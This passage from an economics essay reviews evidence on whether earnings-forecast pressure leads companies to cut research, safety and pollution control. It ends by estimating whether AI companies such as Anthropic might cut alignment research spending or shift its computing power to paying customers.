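They argue that research should be especially sensitive to reporting pressure because companies expense it. But before the FASB's 1974 rule, companies could capitalise some research, and cutting capitalised research would have raised profit by less. The effect could therefore be larger today. Alternatively, it may have come from investors' impatience with slow projects, as in Gigler and colleagues' model, rather than from the accounting.

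#### What share prices add

If quarterly reporting harms companies, their shares should fall when a regulator announces it. Over the three days around the SEC's announcement of quarterly reporting in September 1969, the shares of companies that reported half-yearly fell about 1%, while those of companies that already reported quarterly didn't change significantly. When President Trump tweeted in August 2018 that he had asked the SEC to consider half-yearly reporting, shares rose 0.6% at companies that depended heavily on innovation and 0.3% at others.

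Fu and colleagues read these movements as evidence that investors expect frequent reporting to cause myopia. But reports also cost money to prepare, and the SEC now estimates that a company would save $198,000 a year by reporting half-yearly. At a discount rate of 10%, that saving is worth about $2 million today, or 0.3% of the value of a $660 million company. Lower costs could therefore explain the whole 2018 rise at many companies of that size or smaller. They can't so easily explain why innovative companies gained more, unless those companies were also smaller, so that the same saving was a larger share of their value.

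### Why British companies did not cut investment

From 2007 to 2014, Britain required companies to publish a statement between their half-yearly reports. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017), in *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*, found no statistically significant change in investment when the rule began. They also found no statistically significant difference in investment between companies that stopped reporting quarterly after the rule ended and those that continued.

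The most likely reason for the difference from the American result is that British companies disclosed much less. They had to describe important events and their general financial position, but they didn't have to publish a profit figure that investors could compare with a forecast. According to Kraft and colleagues, 94% of the companies that the rule forced to start issuing these statements gave no quarterly sales or earnings. Even the brief half-yearly report that the SEC introduced in 1955 had included both.

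The British rule required so little that Unilever could stop issuing full quarterly reports in 2009, while the rule was still in force. Paul Polman, the chief executive who made the change, later said that managers no longer discussed whether to delay a brand launch by a month or two because of quarterly commitments. He was defending his own decision, so his account is only weak evidence that the company invested more.

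The end of the British rule was also a weak test, because fewer than one company in ten had stopped quarterly reporting by the end of 2015. Those that stopped had chosen to, and they may already have had unusually patient investors. The rule began in 2007, just before a financial crisis that disrupted investment everywhere. This would have made a modest effect hard to detect, so a statistically insignificant result doesn't mean that the effect was zero.

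Ernstberger and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*, found that European companies overproduced and cut discretionary spending more when they had to move from half-yearly to quarterly reporting. The quarterly reporting rules came from the same European directive as the British rules and also required only narrative statements. This complicates the first explanation, since statements without profit figures seem to have put some pressure on managers. But companies can bring forward a cut in advertising, or overproduce for a quarter, without changing how much they invest over several years. The two results are compatible if the European statements affected the timing of spending more than its total.

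Singapore required quarterly reports only from companies above a certain market value. *The Effect of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting on Firm Value* (Kajüter, Klassmann and Nienhaus, 2019) compares companies on either side of that threshold. It finds that the requirement reduced the value of smaller companies, but finds no sign that it made them invest less. The fall in value might simply have come from the cost of reporting. This comparison is good at ruling out other differences between the two groups, but its results apply only to companies near the threshold, which were small.

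None of these results settles the question for research. Fu and colleagues point to two earlier studies of analyst coverage that, like Shore's study of forecasts, relied on broker mergers. Greater coverage led companies to spend more on capital investment, perhaps because they could raise money more cheaply, but to innovate less. The same pressure may therefore affect capital investment and research in opposite ways, so a study that finds no change in capital spending can't rule out a cut in research.

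### The American proposal for half-yearly reports

This evidence became politically relevant in May 2026, when the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones, alongside the annual report. The agency used the American studies cautiously, even though they found that companies invested and invented less after reporting became more frequent.

In its economic analysis, the SEC accepts that there is "some evidence" that less frequent reporting could reduce short-termism, but says the evidence on companies' real decisions is mixed. It cites Kraft and colleagues and Fu and colleagues on one side, and the British and Singaporean studies on the other. It warns that investors, technology and markets have changed greatly since 1970, and that British statements contained much less than an American quarterly report. It doubts that reporting less often would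 affect investments meant to pay off in five or ten years, and suggests that executive pay and earnings guidance may matter more.

The SEC's main argument is about cost and choice. It estimates that three quarterly reports cost a company $330,000 a year directly and one half-yearly report costs $132,000, so switching would save $198,000. About 6,000 companies could choose to switch. For its paperwork estimates, the agency assumes about 1,195 half-yearly reports a year, or about one for every five of those companies.

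The SEC also lists possible harms from less frequent reporting. Investors would have to wait longer for news, and those who can afford other sources of information, such as satellite images of shops' car parks, would gain an advantage over those who can't. Shareholders might also take longer to notice a bad strategy. An earlier study by Fu, Kraft and Zhang, which examined changes in how often American companies reported between 1951 and 1973, found that companies that reported more often could raise money from shareholders more cheaply. Reporting less often could therefore make some investments more expensive to finance.

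#### Would half-yearly reporting remove the targets?

Letting companies switch to half-yearly reports might do little to reduce the pressure on managers, because companies could still announce quarterly profits in press releases. By the SEC's count, companies already issue a separate earnings release for about 75% of quarters. Analysts could continue to forecast quarterly profits, and a company that kept announcing them would face the same four targets a year. Lenders often require quarterly or even monthly figures too.

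Companies may also find it hard to stay silent. Kraft and colleagues describe a model by Edmans and colleagues in which managers would do better to promise to disclose less, but can't keep the promise. A manager with a good quarter gains by announcing it. If companies with good results do so, investors will assume that a silent company had a bad quarter, so even a company with average results has a reason to speak. If the model is right, an option to report less often would probably help fewer companies than a rule that applied to all of them.

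The companies most likely to switch to half-yearly reports may also gain the least freedom from earnings targets. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, defended the proposal with the example of biotechnology companies that wait years for approval to sell a product (CFi.CN, *SEC主席力挺半年报可选方案 称可减轻企业披露负担*, 2026). Such companies would save money that they could spend on research, but investors already judge them mainly on their drug trials.

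#### What the comment letters said

By 8 August, 99.5% of more than 170,000 original letters from the public opposed the proposal, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The count was kept by Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University. In *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent*, an article for the general public, Zach (2026) wrote that no federal rule proposal had ever drawn so much opposition.

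Almazora (2026) reported in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* that the Investment Adviser Association, the CFA Institute (which represents investment professionals) and the CFP Board (which certifies financial planners) had warned that half-yearly reports would widen gaps in information and raise costs for advisers and their clients. Their members use the reports in their work, so they know what would be lost, but they would also bear part of the cost of replacing it. Their objection doesn't depend on whether quarterly reporting causes myopia, because half-yearly reporting could encourage research and still leave small investors worse informed.

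*Comment Letter on the Proposed Semiannual Reporting Rule* (Minow, 2026), by the long-standing shareholders' rights campaigner Nell Minow, endorsed an argument by Marcie Frost, the chief executive of the pension fund CalPERS. Frost wrote that if the SEC wants companies to think further ahead, it would do better to discourage them from issuing quarterly earnings guidance. This fits what companies that gave a lot of guidance told Graham and colleagues in their survey, and the SEC's own remark that guidance may matter more than how often companies report. But analysts would still publish forecasts without guidance, so companies would still have a consensus forecast to meet.

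Academics were divided. Four Wharton professors concluded that the SEC had overstated the proposal's benefits and understated its harms, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). Rice Business' *10q rarely breaks earnings news so why keep it* is more sympathetic to letting firms choose, and concludes that research favours making quarterly reports optional over abolishing them. It notes that these filings rarely contain the first news of a company's earnings but still provide a standard record that an accountant has reviewed.

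The SEC had not adopted the rule by late November 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton still described it as a proposal. If the SEC adopts it, researchers will for the first time be able to compare companies that report half-yearly with those that report quarterly in the modern American market. But companies will choose how often they report, so the comparison will be less convincing than one based on the compulsory changes of 1955 and 1970.

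### Companies that almost went public

When a company joins the stock market, it starts reporting quarterly, but it also gains analysts, a daily share price and new owners, some of whom may trade often. Its founders and staff can sell their shares, and it has more money to spend. Studies of listing therefore measure the combined effect of these changes.

Comparing listed companies with private ones, or the same company before and after it lists, can easily mislead. Companies often go public just after a major invention succeeds, and their next inventions would probably be less impressive even if they had stayed private.

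To avoid this problem, Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, studied only US companies that applied to sell shares to the public between 1985 and 2003. About 1,500 completed the sale, and about 300 withdrew and stayed private. Those that withdrew might have been weaker, so instead of simply comparing the two groups, he relied on the fact that companies often withdraw when the stock market falls in the weeks after they apply. A two-month fall in the Nasdaq, where most of them planned to list, has little to do with the quality of a particular company's research over the next five years.

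For example, suppose 100 companies apply to go public just before the market rises and 90 of them list, while another 100 apply just before it falls and only 70 list. Over the next five years, the first group's patents receive 8% fewer citations on average than the second group's. If the market affected later patents only by changing which companies listed, the 20 extra listings must account for the whole difference, so listing reduced citations by about 40% at those 20 companies (8% ÷ 0.2).

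Bernstein estimated that companies that went public produced about as many patents as they would have otherwise, but that each patent received about 40% fewer citations on average. This suggests that the companies turned to safer, more incremental research. Many of their inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential patents than before.

Listed companies made up for some of this by hiring new inventors and acquiring other companies, and the patents they bought were of higher quality than the ones they produced themselves. Going public therefore seems to have changed where companies got their inventions, and it may not have reduced the total. A small company may do the risky research and sell the result to a listed one.

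It is harder to say how much of the change came from pressure to report good earnings. Inventors with newly valuable shares may leave to start companies even if nobody has cut the research budget, and a company may buy inventions simply because it now has the money. But one of Bernstein's results suggests that managers feared for their jobs. The quality of innovation fell less at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to dismiss. This fits Aghion and colleagues' argument that managers avoid risky research when a failure could cost them their position.

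The estimate also applies only to companies whose listing plans depended on a short-term swing in the market. A company strong enough to list in any conditions might respond differently to listing. A fall in the Nasdaq could also affect research directly, by making it harder to raise money from venture capitalists. That would tend to hurt the companies that withdrew, making the harm from listing look smaller than it was.

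### Investment at listed and private companies

Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, compared listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries between 2001 and 2011. Private companies invested an average of 6.8% of their assets a year, and listed companies 3.7%. (Kraft and colleagues give these two figures as the range of the gap, but the numbers appear to be the averages for the two groups, which would make the gap about 3.1 points.) Private companies also increased investment more when their opportunities improved.

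Two results make it more likely that listing itself caused the difference between public and private companies, rather than private companies being younger or having more room to grow. The difference was largest in industries where share prices respond most to earnings news, which is where managers have most reason to worry about a disappointing quarter. Asker and colleagues also followed companies that listed only so that their existing owners could sell shares. These companies raised no new money, and their investment became less responsive to opportunities after they listed.

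As in Kraft and colleagues' study, investment here means mainly fixed assets. The data on private companies didn't include research spending, and counting it could reverse the comparison. Suppose a private company spends 6.8% of its assets on equipment and 1% on research, while a listed one spends 3.7% on equipment and 6% on research. The listed company invests more in total but would look short-sighted in a study that counted only equipment.

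Feldman, Kawano, Patel and colleagues (2021), in *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms*, used US tax returns, which cover research as well as other investment. After weighting the data to make listed and private companies comparable, they found that listed companies invested more overall, especially in research. Companies also devoted a larger share of their investment to research after they listed, and a smaller share if they later went private. The stock market seems well suited to financing research, because a bank can't seize and resell a failed experiment if the borrower defaults.

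*Financial Dependence and Innovation* (Acharya and Xu, 2017) found that the advantage of being listed depended on the industry. Listed companies spent more on research and had better patents than similar private ones in industries where companies needed a lot of outside money, but not in industries where they could pay for research out of their own profits. Companies that need outside money may accept some pressure from investors because they couldn't afford the research without them.

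Access to money can also affect physical investment. Gilje and Taillard (2016), in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, studied natural gas drilling in the United States and found that private companies responded less than listed ones to new opportunities, the opposite of what Asker and colleagues found. When a new kind of well required a great deal of capital, private companies often sold their sites to listed ones. The study covers only one industry, but its data on individual projects make it easier to compare companies with similar opportunities.

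These findings conflict with Bernstein's less than they seem to, because a company can spend more on research after it lists and still attempt fewer risky ideas. They also don't rule out cuts around earnings targets. A listed company might spend $60 million on research in most years and $57 million when it is about to miss a forecast, while a similar private company never spends more than $40 million. Listing would then raise research spending on average, even though the pressure of being listed causes some wasteful cuts.

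### Cancer treatments that take too long to test

Most of these studies measure how much companies invest or how many patents they produce. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, asked instead whether companies avoid projects because they take a long time. They studied cancer drugs because the length of a clinical trial depends heavily on how long patients live. To show that a drug extends life, researchers usually have to wait until enough patients have died. One trial for advanced prostate cancer took about three years, while one for prostate cancer that hadn't spread took 18 years.

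Companies ran far more trials for advanced cancers than for early ones. Cancer types and stages with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 9% fewer trials. Weak demand seems an unlikely reason, because there are many early-stage patients and they have many years of life to gain. But treatment for early cancers might be harder to improve, because surgery often cures them.

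Blood cancers help separate these explanations. Doctors can judge treatments for leukaemia and similar diseases from blood and bone marrow tests, and regulators accept those results, so a trial can be short even when patients live for many years. Budish and colleagues found that high survival rates didn't discourage trials for blood cancers, as they should have if companies avoided early-stage cancers because the science was harder or the demand weaker. They estimated that Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the longer wait for trial results in other cancers.

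Short-sighted managers are only one possible cause. A US patent lasts 20 years from application, and companies usually apply before they begin trials. Without the extensions the law allows, a drug that needs three years of trials would have 17 years of protection left, while one that needs 18 years would have two. Even a company with completely patient owners would hesitate to fund the second drug, because competitors could copy it soon after it went on sale.

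A profit is also worth less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 10%, $1 billion is worth about $750 million today if it arrives in three years and about $180 million if it arrives in 18. Managers are short-sighted only if they discount future profits more heavily than their shareholders or society would want, and the number of trials can't show whether they do.

Which policies would help depends on whether firms avoid drugs that need long trials because the patent runs during the trials or because managers are impatient. Accepting earlier signs that a drug works would shorten the trials and encourage investment in either case. Starting the patent's protection when the drug goes on sale would solve the patent problem but not the impatience. Less frequent earnings reports would not affect the patent problem, and the SEC doubts that they would have much effect on projects that take even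 five or ten years to pay off.

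## Worker injuries and pollution at firms that just meet forecasts

Companies publish how much they spend on research, but rarely what they spend on machine guards, safety training or chimney filters, because they report those costs as part of larger items. The benefit of this safety and pollution spending is also hard to see, since it consists of injuries and pollution that don't happen.

Researchers have therefore measured the harm instead of the spending. If managers neglect safety to meet a forecast, injuries should be higher in years when their company just meets one. A single site can't show this because injuries vary too much by chance. A factory with 500 workers and an average of 18 injuries a year will often have 14 or 22, so nobody would notice if a cut in safety spending caused two more. Across thousands of sites, most of that chance variation averages out.

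### Injury rates on either side of the forecast

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used injury records that US workplaces reported to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 2002 and 2011. They matched each factory or warehouse to the company that owned it and excluded financial firms and regulated industries. The sample had 35,350 annual site records from 868 companies, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog.

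Caskey and Ozel sorted companies into four groups: those that missed the analysts' forecast by a lot, those that just missed it, those that met it or beat it by no more than two cents a share, and those that beat it by more. The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees at sites whose parent company just met the forecast and 3.69 at the others, a gap of 15%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. When Caskey and Ozel allowed for other differences between sites and companies, the gap was between 5% and 15%. They usually give it as 12%, or about two more injuries a year at a plant with 500 workers. The injuries counted were serious enough to keep people off work or need professional medical attention.

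Strong orders don't explain the pattern well. They could raise profit, which helps a company meet its forecast, and also cause injuries through overtime and tired workers. But then companies that beat forecasts comfortably should have had the most injuries, and they had fewer than companies that just met them. A shortage of money doesn't explain the pattern well either. A 2016 study by Cohn and Wardlaw, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found more injuries at companies with cash flow problems or rising debt. But companies that missed their forecasts should have been in more financial trouble than those that just met them, and they also had fewer injuries.

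The two-cent limit puts companies with low earnings per share in the just-met group more often, because two cents is 10% of earnings for a company that earns $0.20 a share but only 0.4% for one that earns $5. If these companies also tend to run more dangerous sites, the group will have more injuries even without pressure to meet forecasts. Controlling for company characteristics reduces this problem, but comparing each company with itself in other years, as a later study of pollution did, works better.

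#### Injuries that employers don't record

Employers compile the injury records, and some workers hide injuries or work through them, so the records miss some injuries. This affects the comparison only if the share of missing injuries changes with earnings pressure. Suppose companies normally record 80% of injuries but only 75% when they are struggling to reach a forecast. If the recorded injury rate were 12% higher at companies under pressure, the true rate would be about 19% higher. Missing records could create the gap only if companies under pressure recorded a larger share of their injuries than other companies did, which seems unlikely.

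*How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes a study by Raghunandan that used penalties for breaking the law instead of injury reports. Companies seemed to commit more safety violations when they were at risk of missing an earnings target. Penalty data miss the violations that regulators don't catch, but they depend less on employers' own injury counts.

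### Faster work or less spending on safety

Caskey and Ozel tested two explanations. Managers may push employees to work faster or longer, which leaves less time for precautions and rest, or they may spend less on things like training, supervision and maintenance.

For the first, they looked at output per employee. A 10% increase went with about 1% more injuries at companies that just met forecasts, relative to other companies. Taken literally, this explains very little, because output per employee would have to more than double to produce a 12% gap in injuries. But a rush at one warehouse can easily fail to show up in the company-wide figure.

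For the second, they used unusually low discretionary spending per employee, a version of Roychowdhury's measure, as a stand-in for safety spending. Injuries were higher at just-met companies where this spending was lower. The measure is a poor stand-in because most discretionary spending has little to do with safety, and it often leaves out factory maintenance, which companies may count as a production cost. The result links injuries to general cost-cutting at these companies, but it can't show that they cut safety spending.

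The evidence also does not show that managers knowingly accepted more injuries. Caskey and Ozel, in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), suggest that managers and workers lose sight of safety because the earnings target is close and an accident seems remote.

### Where injuries cost the company more

If that is right, the link should be weaker where injuries have more obvious consequences for the company. Caskey and Ozel found this in three settings. Among companies that just met forecasts, injury rates were about 6.4% lower where unions had a larger presence. They were 4.8% lower in states where employers pay high premiums to insure workers against injury, since a bad safety record raises the premium further. Injury rates were also lower at companies that relied heavily on government contracts, where a poor safety record can disqualify a company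 from bidding.

Unionised industries differ from others in many ways, so the union result could have another cause. Astvansh, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Labor Unionization and Real Earnings Management*, used a stronger design, comparing companies where a union had narrowly won a workplace election with companies where it had narrowly lost. The outcome of such a close vote is largely luck, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Real earnings management was lower where the union had won. However, the difference was smaller when managers were under more pressure to manage earnings, so unions may restrain managers least when restraint is most needed. The study did not measure injuries.

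Insurance premiums reflect only some of the harm. Between half and three-quarters of injured workers who are eligible for cash benefits receive them, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers. An injury that keeps someone off work for a week or more lowers their earnings by about 20% on average for at least ten years.

It is less clear that these cuts are myopic, because workers bear so much of the harm that the company may lose little in the long run. But Cohn and Wardlaw found that company values fall when injury rates rise, which suggests that shareholders pay for some of the harm.

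### Toxic releases in years when companies just met forecasts

*Meet, Beat, and Pollute* (Thomas, Yao, Zhang and Zhu, 2022) applied the two-cent test to pollution. Many US plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The study covered 559 companies with 4,518 plants from 1994 to 2018. It compared each company's releases in years when the company just met the forecast with its releases in other years, adjusting for industry-wide changes.

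Releases were about 15% higher in years when companies just met the forecast. That is roughly 194,000 pounds of chemicals for a company with average releases, but it would be only about 6,600 pounds for the median company, because a few very large polluters raise the average. Releases were not significantly higher in years when companies missed the forecast badly or beat it comfortably than in years when they just missed it.

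Thomas and colleagues also tested directly whether the plants polluted more because they produced more, using plants' reports of how their output had changed since the year before. Output was not unusually high in the years when firms just met forecasts, while the cost of goods sold fell relative to sales. This suggests that the plants probably spent less on controlling pollution. Outsiders can't see that spending, however, so the plants may instead have used cheaper, dirtier raw materials.

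The same companies showed no sign of cutting research, advertising or overheads in those years. Pollution control may have been the easiest thing for these manufacturers to cut, in which case a study of their research budgets would have found no response to the forecast.

#### How quickly a plant can change its emissions

A company can switch off some pollution controls temporarily. Thomas and colleagues give the example of Texas Instruments, which just met its forecast in 2009 and released an extra 6.4 tons of hydrogen fluoride, a gas that chip factories can remove with equipment called a wet scrubber. They estimate that this added about ten cents a share to pre-tax earnings, but they use costs derived from Intel's data and caution that these may not apply to Texas Instruments. The estimate implies that the company saved more than $130 million, or over $20 million a ton, which seems far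 too much for turning off equipment it already owned.

*Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wei, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that plants can adjust their pollution quickly. Daily satellite data from China showed that manufacturers polluted less while investors were visiting. They ran their pollution controls harder rather than stopping production.

Such quick adjustment may explain why the evidence on pollution differs from the evidence on research. Terry found slower research growth using forecasts from around the start of the year, whereas the pollution result was strongest with the last forecasts before the earnings announcement and faded with earlier ones. Thomas and colleagues instead think the result faded because early forecasts are a less accurate guide to the target managers expected. Annual totals can't settle which explanation is right, because they don't show when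 in the year a plant released its chemicals.

#### More pollution where regulators watch less

Companies that just met forecasts did not release more lead, ozone or sulphur dioxide, which regulators monitor in real time. The increase was also limited to chemicals released into the air, which are harder to trace than those released into water or onto land. The lead and ozone results are less certain because fewer companies release these pollutants. Together, though, the findings suggest that managers cut pollution control mainly where they are least likely to be caught.

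Liu, Shen and colleagues found in *Gone with the wind* that companies in China under earnings pressure also emitted more sulphur dioxide between 2003 and 2012, especially where monitoring and enforcement were weak. The increase was limited to companies owned by the central government, which local regulators may have struggled to control.

Thomas and colleagues expected companies with good environmental ratings to better resist the pressure. Those companies did pollute less in general, but their releases rose more than other companies' did when they just met a forecast. Within a company, the increase also tended to come from plants with cleaner records. The researchers' explanation is that regulators and the public are more likely to forgive one bad year when the record is good. A company's reputation for responsibility may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do when profit is slightly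 short.

Releases were lower in a company's other years, so the increase seems to be temporary. But lower releases in later years don't undo the harm, whereas a company can sometimes catch up on research it has postponed.

### Unpaid wages

Raghunandan (2021) ran the same test on wage theft (illegally underpaying workers, for example by refusing to pay overtime or making them under-report their hours). Large US companies were 13.7% more likely to commit wage theft in years when they just met the forecast. Investigators eventually detected it in about 9% of the annual records, so the 13.7% increase is a little over one percentage point.

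Wage theft isn't a cut to hidden investment, because paying the wages in full wouldn't have brought the company much profit later. It is still useful evidence about earnings targets because, unlike low overheads, it can't be part of a legitimate business strategy.

The objection about busy companies applies here too, since a company with more overtime has more chances not to pay for it. The dates are also imprecise, because the average violation lasted 817 days, so many continued through years when the company's earnings were not close to a forecast. If the effect is real, this imprecision probably makes the estimate too small.

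A separate test also suggests that executives influence wage theft. Between 2008 and 2013, US appeals courts disagreed about whether executives were personally liable for it. Wage theft rose at companies based in regions where the courts reduced that liability and fell where they increased it.

### Analysts, short sellers and rising costs

Other studies suggest that the pressure comes from headquarters. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that sites usually had fewer violations if managers could travel to them easily from head office. When those managers were under pressure to meet forecasts, the easily reached sites had more violations. The magazine also describes research in which injury rates were 10% higher at companies targeted by short sellers (investors betting on a fall in the share price). In another study it describes, safety improved in the two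 years after private equity firms took companies off the stock market, but a buyout changes much more than the earnings target, and the new owners want a clean safety record when they sell.

Analysts may also make workplaces safer. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed, especially in industries with weak unions. In an earlier version, they found that these companies invested more in safety. Managers also discussed safety more often on calls with investors when more analysts were present. These findings are compatible with Caskey and Ozel's result, because analysts could encourage safety in most years while their forecasts still tempt managers to neglect it when profit is slightly short.

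Two studies examined costs that the law imposed on companies. In California, Davies, Park and Stansbury (2024), in *Minimum Wages and Workplace Injuries*, found that a 10% rise in the minimum wage increased injury rates by 11% in the occupations and areas most exposed to it. *Climate Policies and Workplace Safety* (2024) examined three sets of US environmental rules and found that safety violations rose at the companies that had to comply. Strong demand is a less likely explanation for these results, because lawmakers and regulators caused the cost pressure. Neither study involves an earnings target, though, and a private company might respond in the same way. The second study also suggests that forcing companies to spend more on one kind of protection can lead them to neglect another.

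Some workplaces must now submit an injury log and a report of individual cases as well as annual totals, according to OSHA's *2024 Work Related Injury and Illness Summary*. Researchers could use the logs and case reports to check whether injuries rise in the last weeks before a company closes its books, which Caskey and Ozel couldn't do with annual data.

Even detailed records would help little in studying rare disasters. Suppose one site in 1,000 has a major explosion each year. A sample of 35,000 annual records would contain about 35 explosions, and if earnings pressure raised the risk by 12% at every site, there would be about four more. The number could easily vary by six from chance alone, so researchers couldn't tell whether companies had neglected to prevent explosions.

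## How far the evidence applies to spending on AI alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, even as the systems become more capable. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether AI companies cut it to meet earnings targets, so the best evidence comes from other industries. In most of those cases, the company had a public earnings target, and managers could quickly cut an expense large enough to affect whether they met it. The spending would have paid off later, and investors couldn't easily see what the company had given up. AI companies meet some of these conditions better than others. Cutting alignment research would probably save them little money, but shifting the research's computing power to serving customers could bring in a lot more.

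### Who has an earnings target

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have traded on the stock market for more than a decade, and analysts forecast their earnings every quarter. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. According to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (2026), it reported its first profit as a listed company in October, mainly because of its AI business. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, have also gone public. OpenAI is still private but is expected to go public in 2027, according to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

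Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on 19 November 2026 after selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). It is the most useful case because AI is its whole business, whereas an alignment team at Alphabet is a tiny part of a group that earns most of its money from advertising.

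Anthropic barely has a consensus forecast yet. By custom, analysts at the banks that sell a new company's shares wait 25 days before publishing forecasts, and Anthropic's prospectus listed 22 such banks. 2027 will be the first year in which Anthropic's managers face forecasts from the start of the year, like those Terry used.

Anthropic's recent results are close to one traditional earnings target, zero profit. The figures come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

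| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than renting under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted margin excludes those charges and share-based pay. On that measure, profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion.

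Managers could therefore treat the same quarter as a miss or a success. Reported net income may also have been useless to them as a target, because no cut to research could have offset Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss, most of which was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.

The share sale is some evidence that investors weren't fixated on whether profit was above zero. Anthropic published the loss on 2 November and sold $81 billion of shares less than three weeks later, and the price rose 17% on the first day. But investors knew that the loss had unusual causes, and they may be less forgiving of results that fall short of what Anthropic has told them to expect.

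Revenue is probably a more pressing target than earnings. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and investors who value a company mainly on its growth will want to know whether the slowdown continues. This makes Anthropic a little like the loss-making biotechnology companies whose investors care more about drug trials than about earnings. A biotechnology company can't make a trial succeed by the end of the quarter, but an AI company with customers waiting can quickly raise revenue by giving them more computing power.

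### How much money a cut would save

Alignment researchers' salaries and the computing power a company rents for their experiments are both expenses, so cutting either can raise profit in the same quarter. But Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta own many of their chips and spread the cost over several years, so cancelling an experiment on those chips saves little more than the cost of electricity.

Long contracts have a similar effect. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and must pay for much of that computing capacity whether or not anyone runs experiments on it. It can easily give up only the capacity it rents at short notice.

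Anthropic's spending on alignment research doesn't appear to be public. Accounting rules require US companies to disclose their total research and development expense, but not how they divide it between making models more capable and making them safer. Outsiders can only calculate what Anthropic would be spending if alignment received different shares of its research budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, so about 60% went to research. If that share still holds, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on computing for research in the third quarter.

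| Alignment's share of research computing (assumed) | Cost in the quarter | Saving from a 25% cut | Share of the $567 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $60 million | $15 million | 3% |
| 5% | $300 million | $75 million | 13% |
| 20% | $1,200 million | $300 million | 53% |

These savings are upper limits, because they assume that Anthropic could stop paying for all the power it didn't use. Dismissing staff would save even less. If Anthropic employed 300 alignment researchers at $1 million a year each, dismissing 75 of them would save about $19 million a quarter before severance pay, or 3% of the loss. The adjusted margin would improve by less, because it already excludes the part of their pay that comes in shares.

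A cut is more useful if the company is only a cent a share short of a forecast. Parekh put Anthropic's value at around $2 trillion in October. At roughly $100 a share, the company would have about 20 billion shares, so a cent a share would come to about $200 million. In the middle row of the table, a 25% cut would then add less than half a cent a share.

A finance chief who needed $500 million could get it faster by cutting the $5.0 billion of spending on short-term computing by a tenth. This cut might still harm alignment research if its experiments were the easiest to postpone, but nobody would have to target that research specifically.

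Because Anthropic is growing quickly, alignment's share of spending could also shrink without a cut to its budget. The company's operating expenses rose 65% between the second and third quarters. If alignment had received 5% of spending in the second quarter and the same amount of money in the third, its share would have fallen to 3%. Funding would look stable in the company's accounts, even though alignment researchers would have to study much larger models with the same resources. Terry's method could in principle detect the slowdown because it measures the growth of research spending rather than its level, but it would require a separate figure for alignment.

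### Giving researchers' computing power to customers

Customers and researchers use much of the same hardware. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Anthropic schedules its training around peak hours to reduce costs. Anthropic therefore already puts customers ahead of some of its research when demand is high.

Computing power is worth more to Anthropic when customers use it than the savings in the table imply. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that its computing bill was $8.9 billion, of which less than a third went on serving customers. That is at least $5.50 of revenue for each dollar spent on computing power for customers. At the same rate, the $75 million of computing power in the middle row of the table would bring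 in about $410 million. Anthropic would have paid for the power anyway, so most of the extra revenue would be profit, which could close up to about 70% of the loss instead of 13%.

The true gain would probably be smaller, because an average is a poor guide to what the next customer would pay. Extra computing power also brings in revenue only if customers want more than the company can supply. But Anthropic was paying a premium for power at short notice, which suggests that it didn't have enough. Even if serving more customers brought in no extra revenue, Anthropic could rent one hour less at the higher price for each hour it took from researchers.

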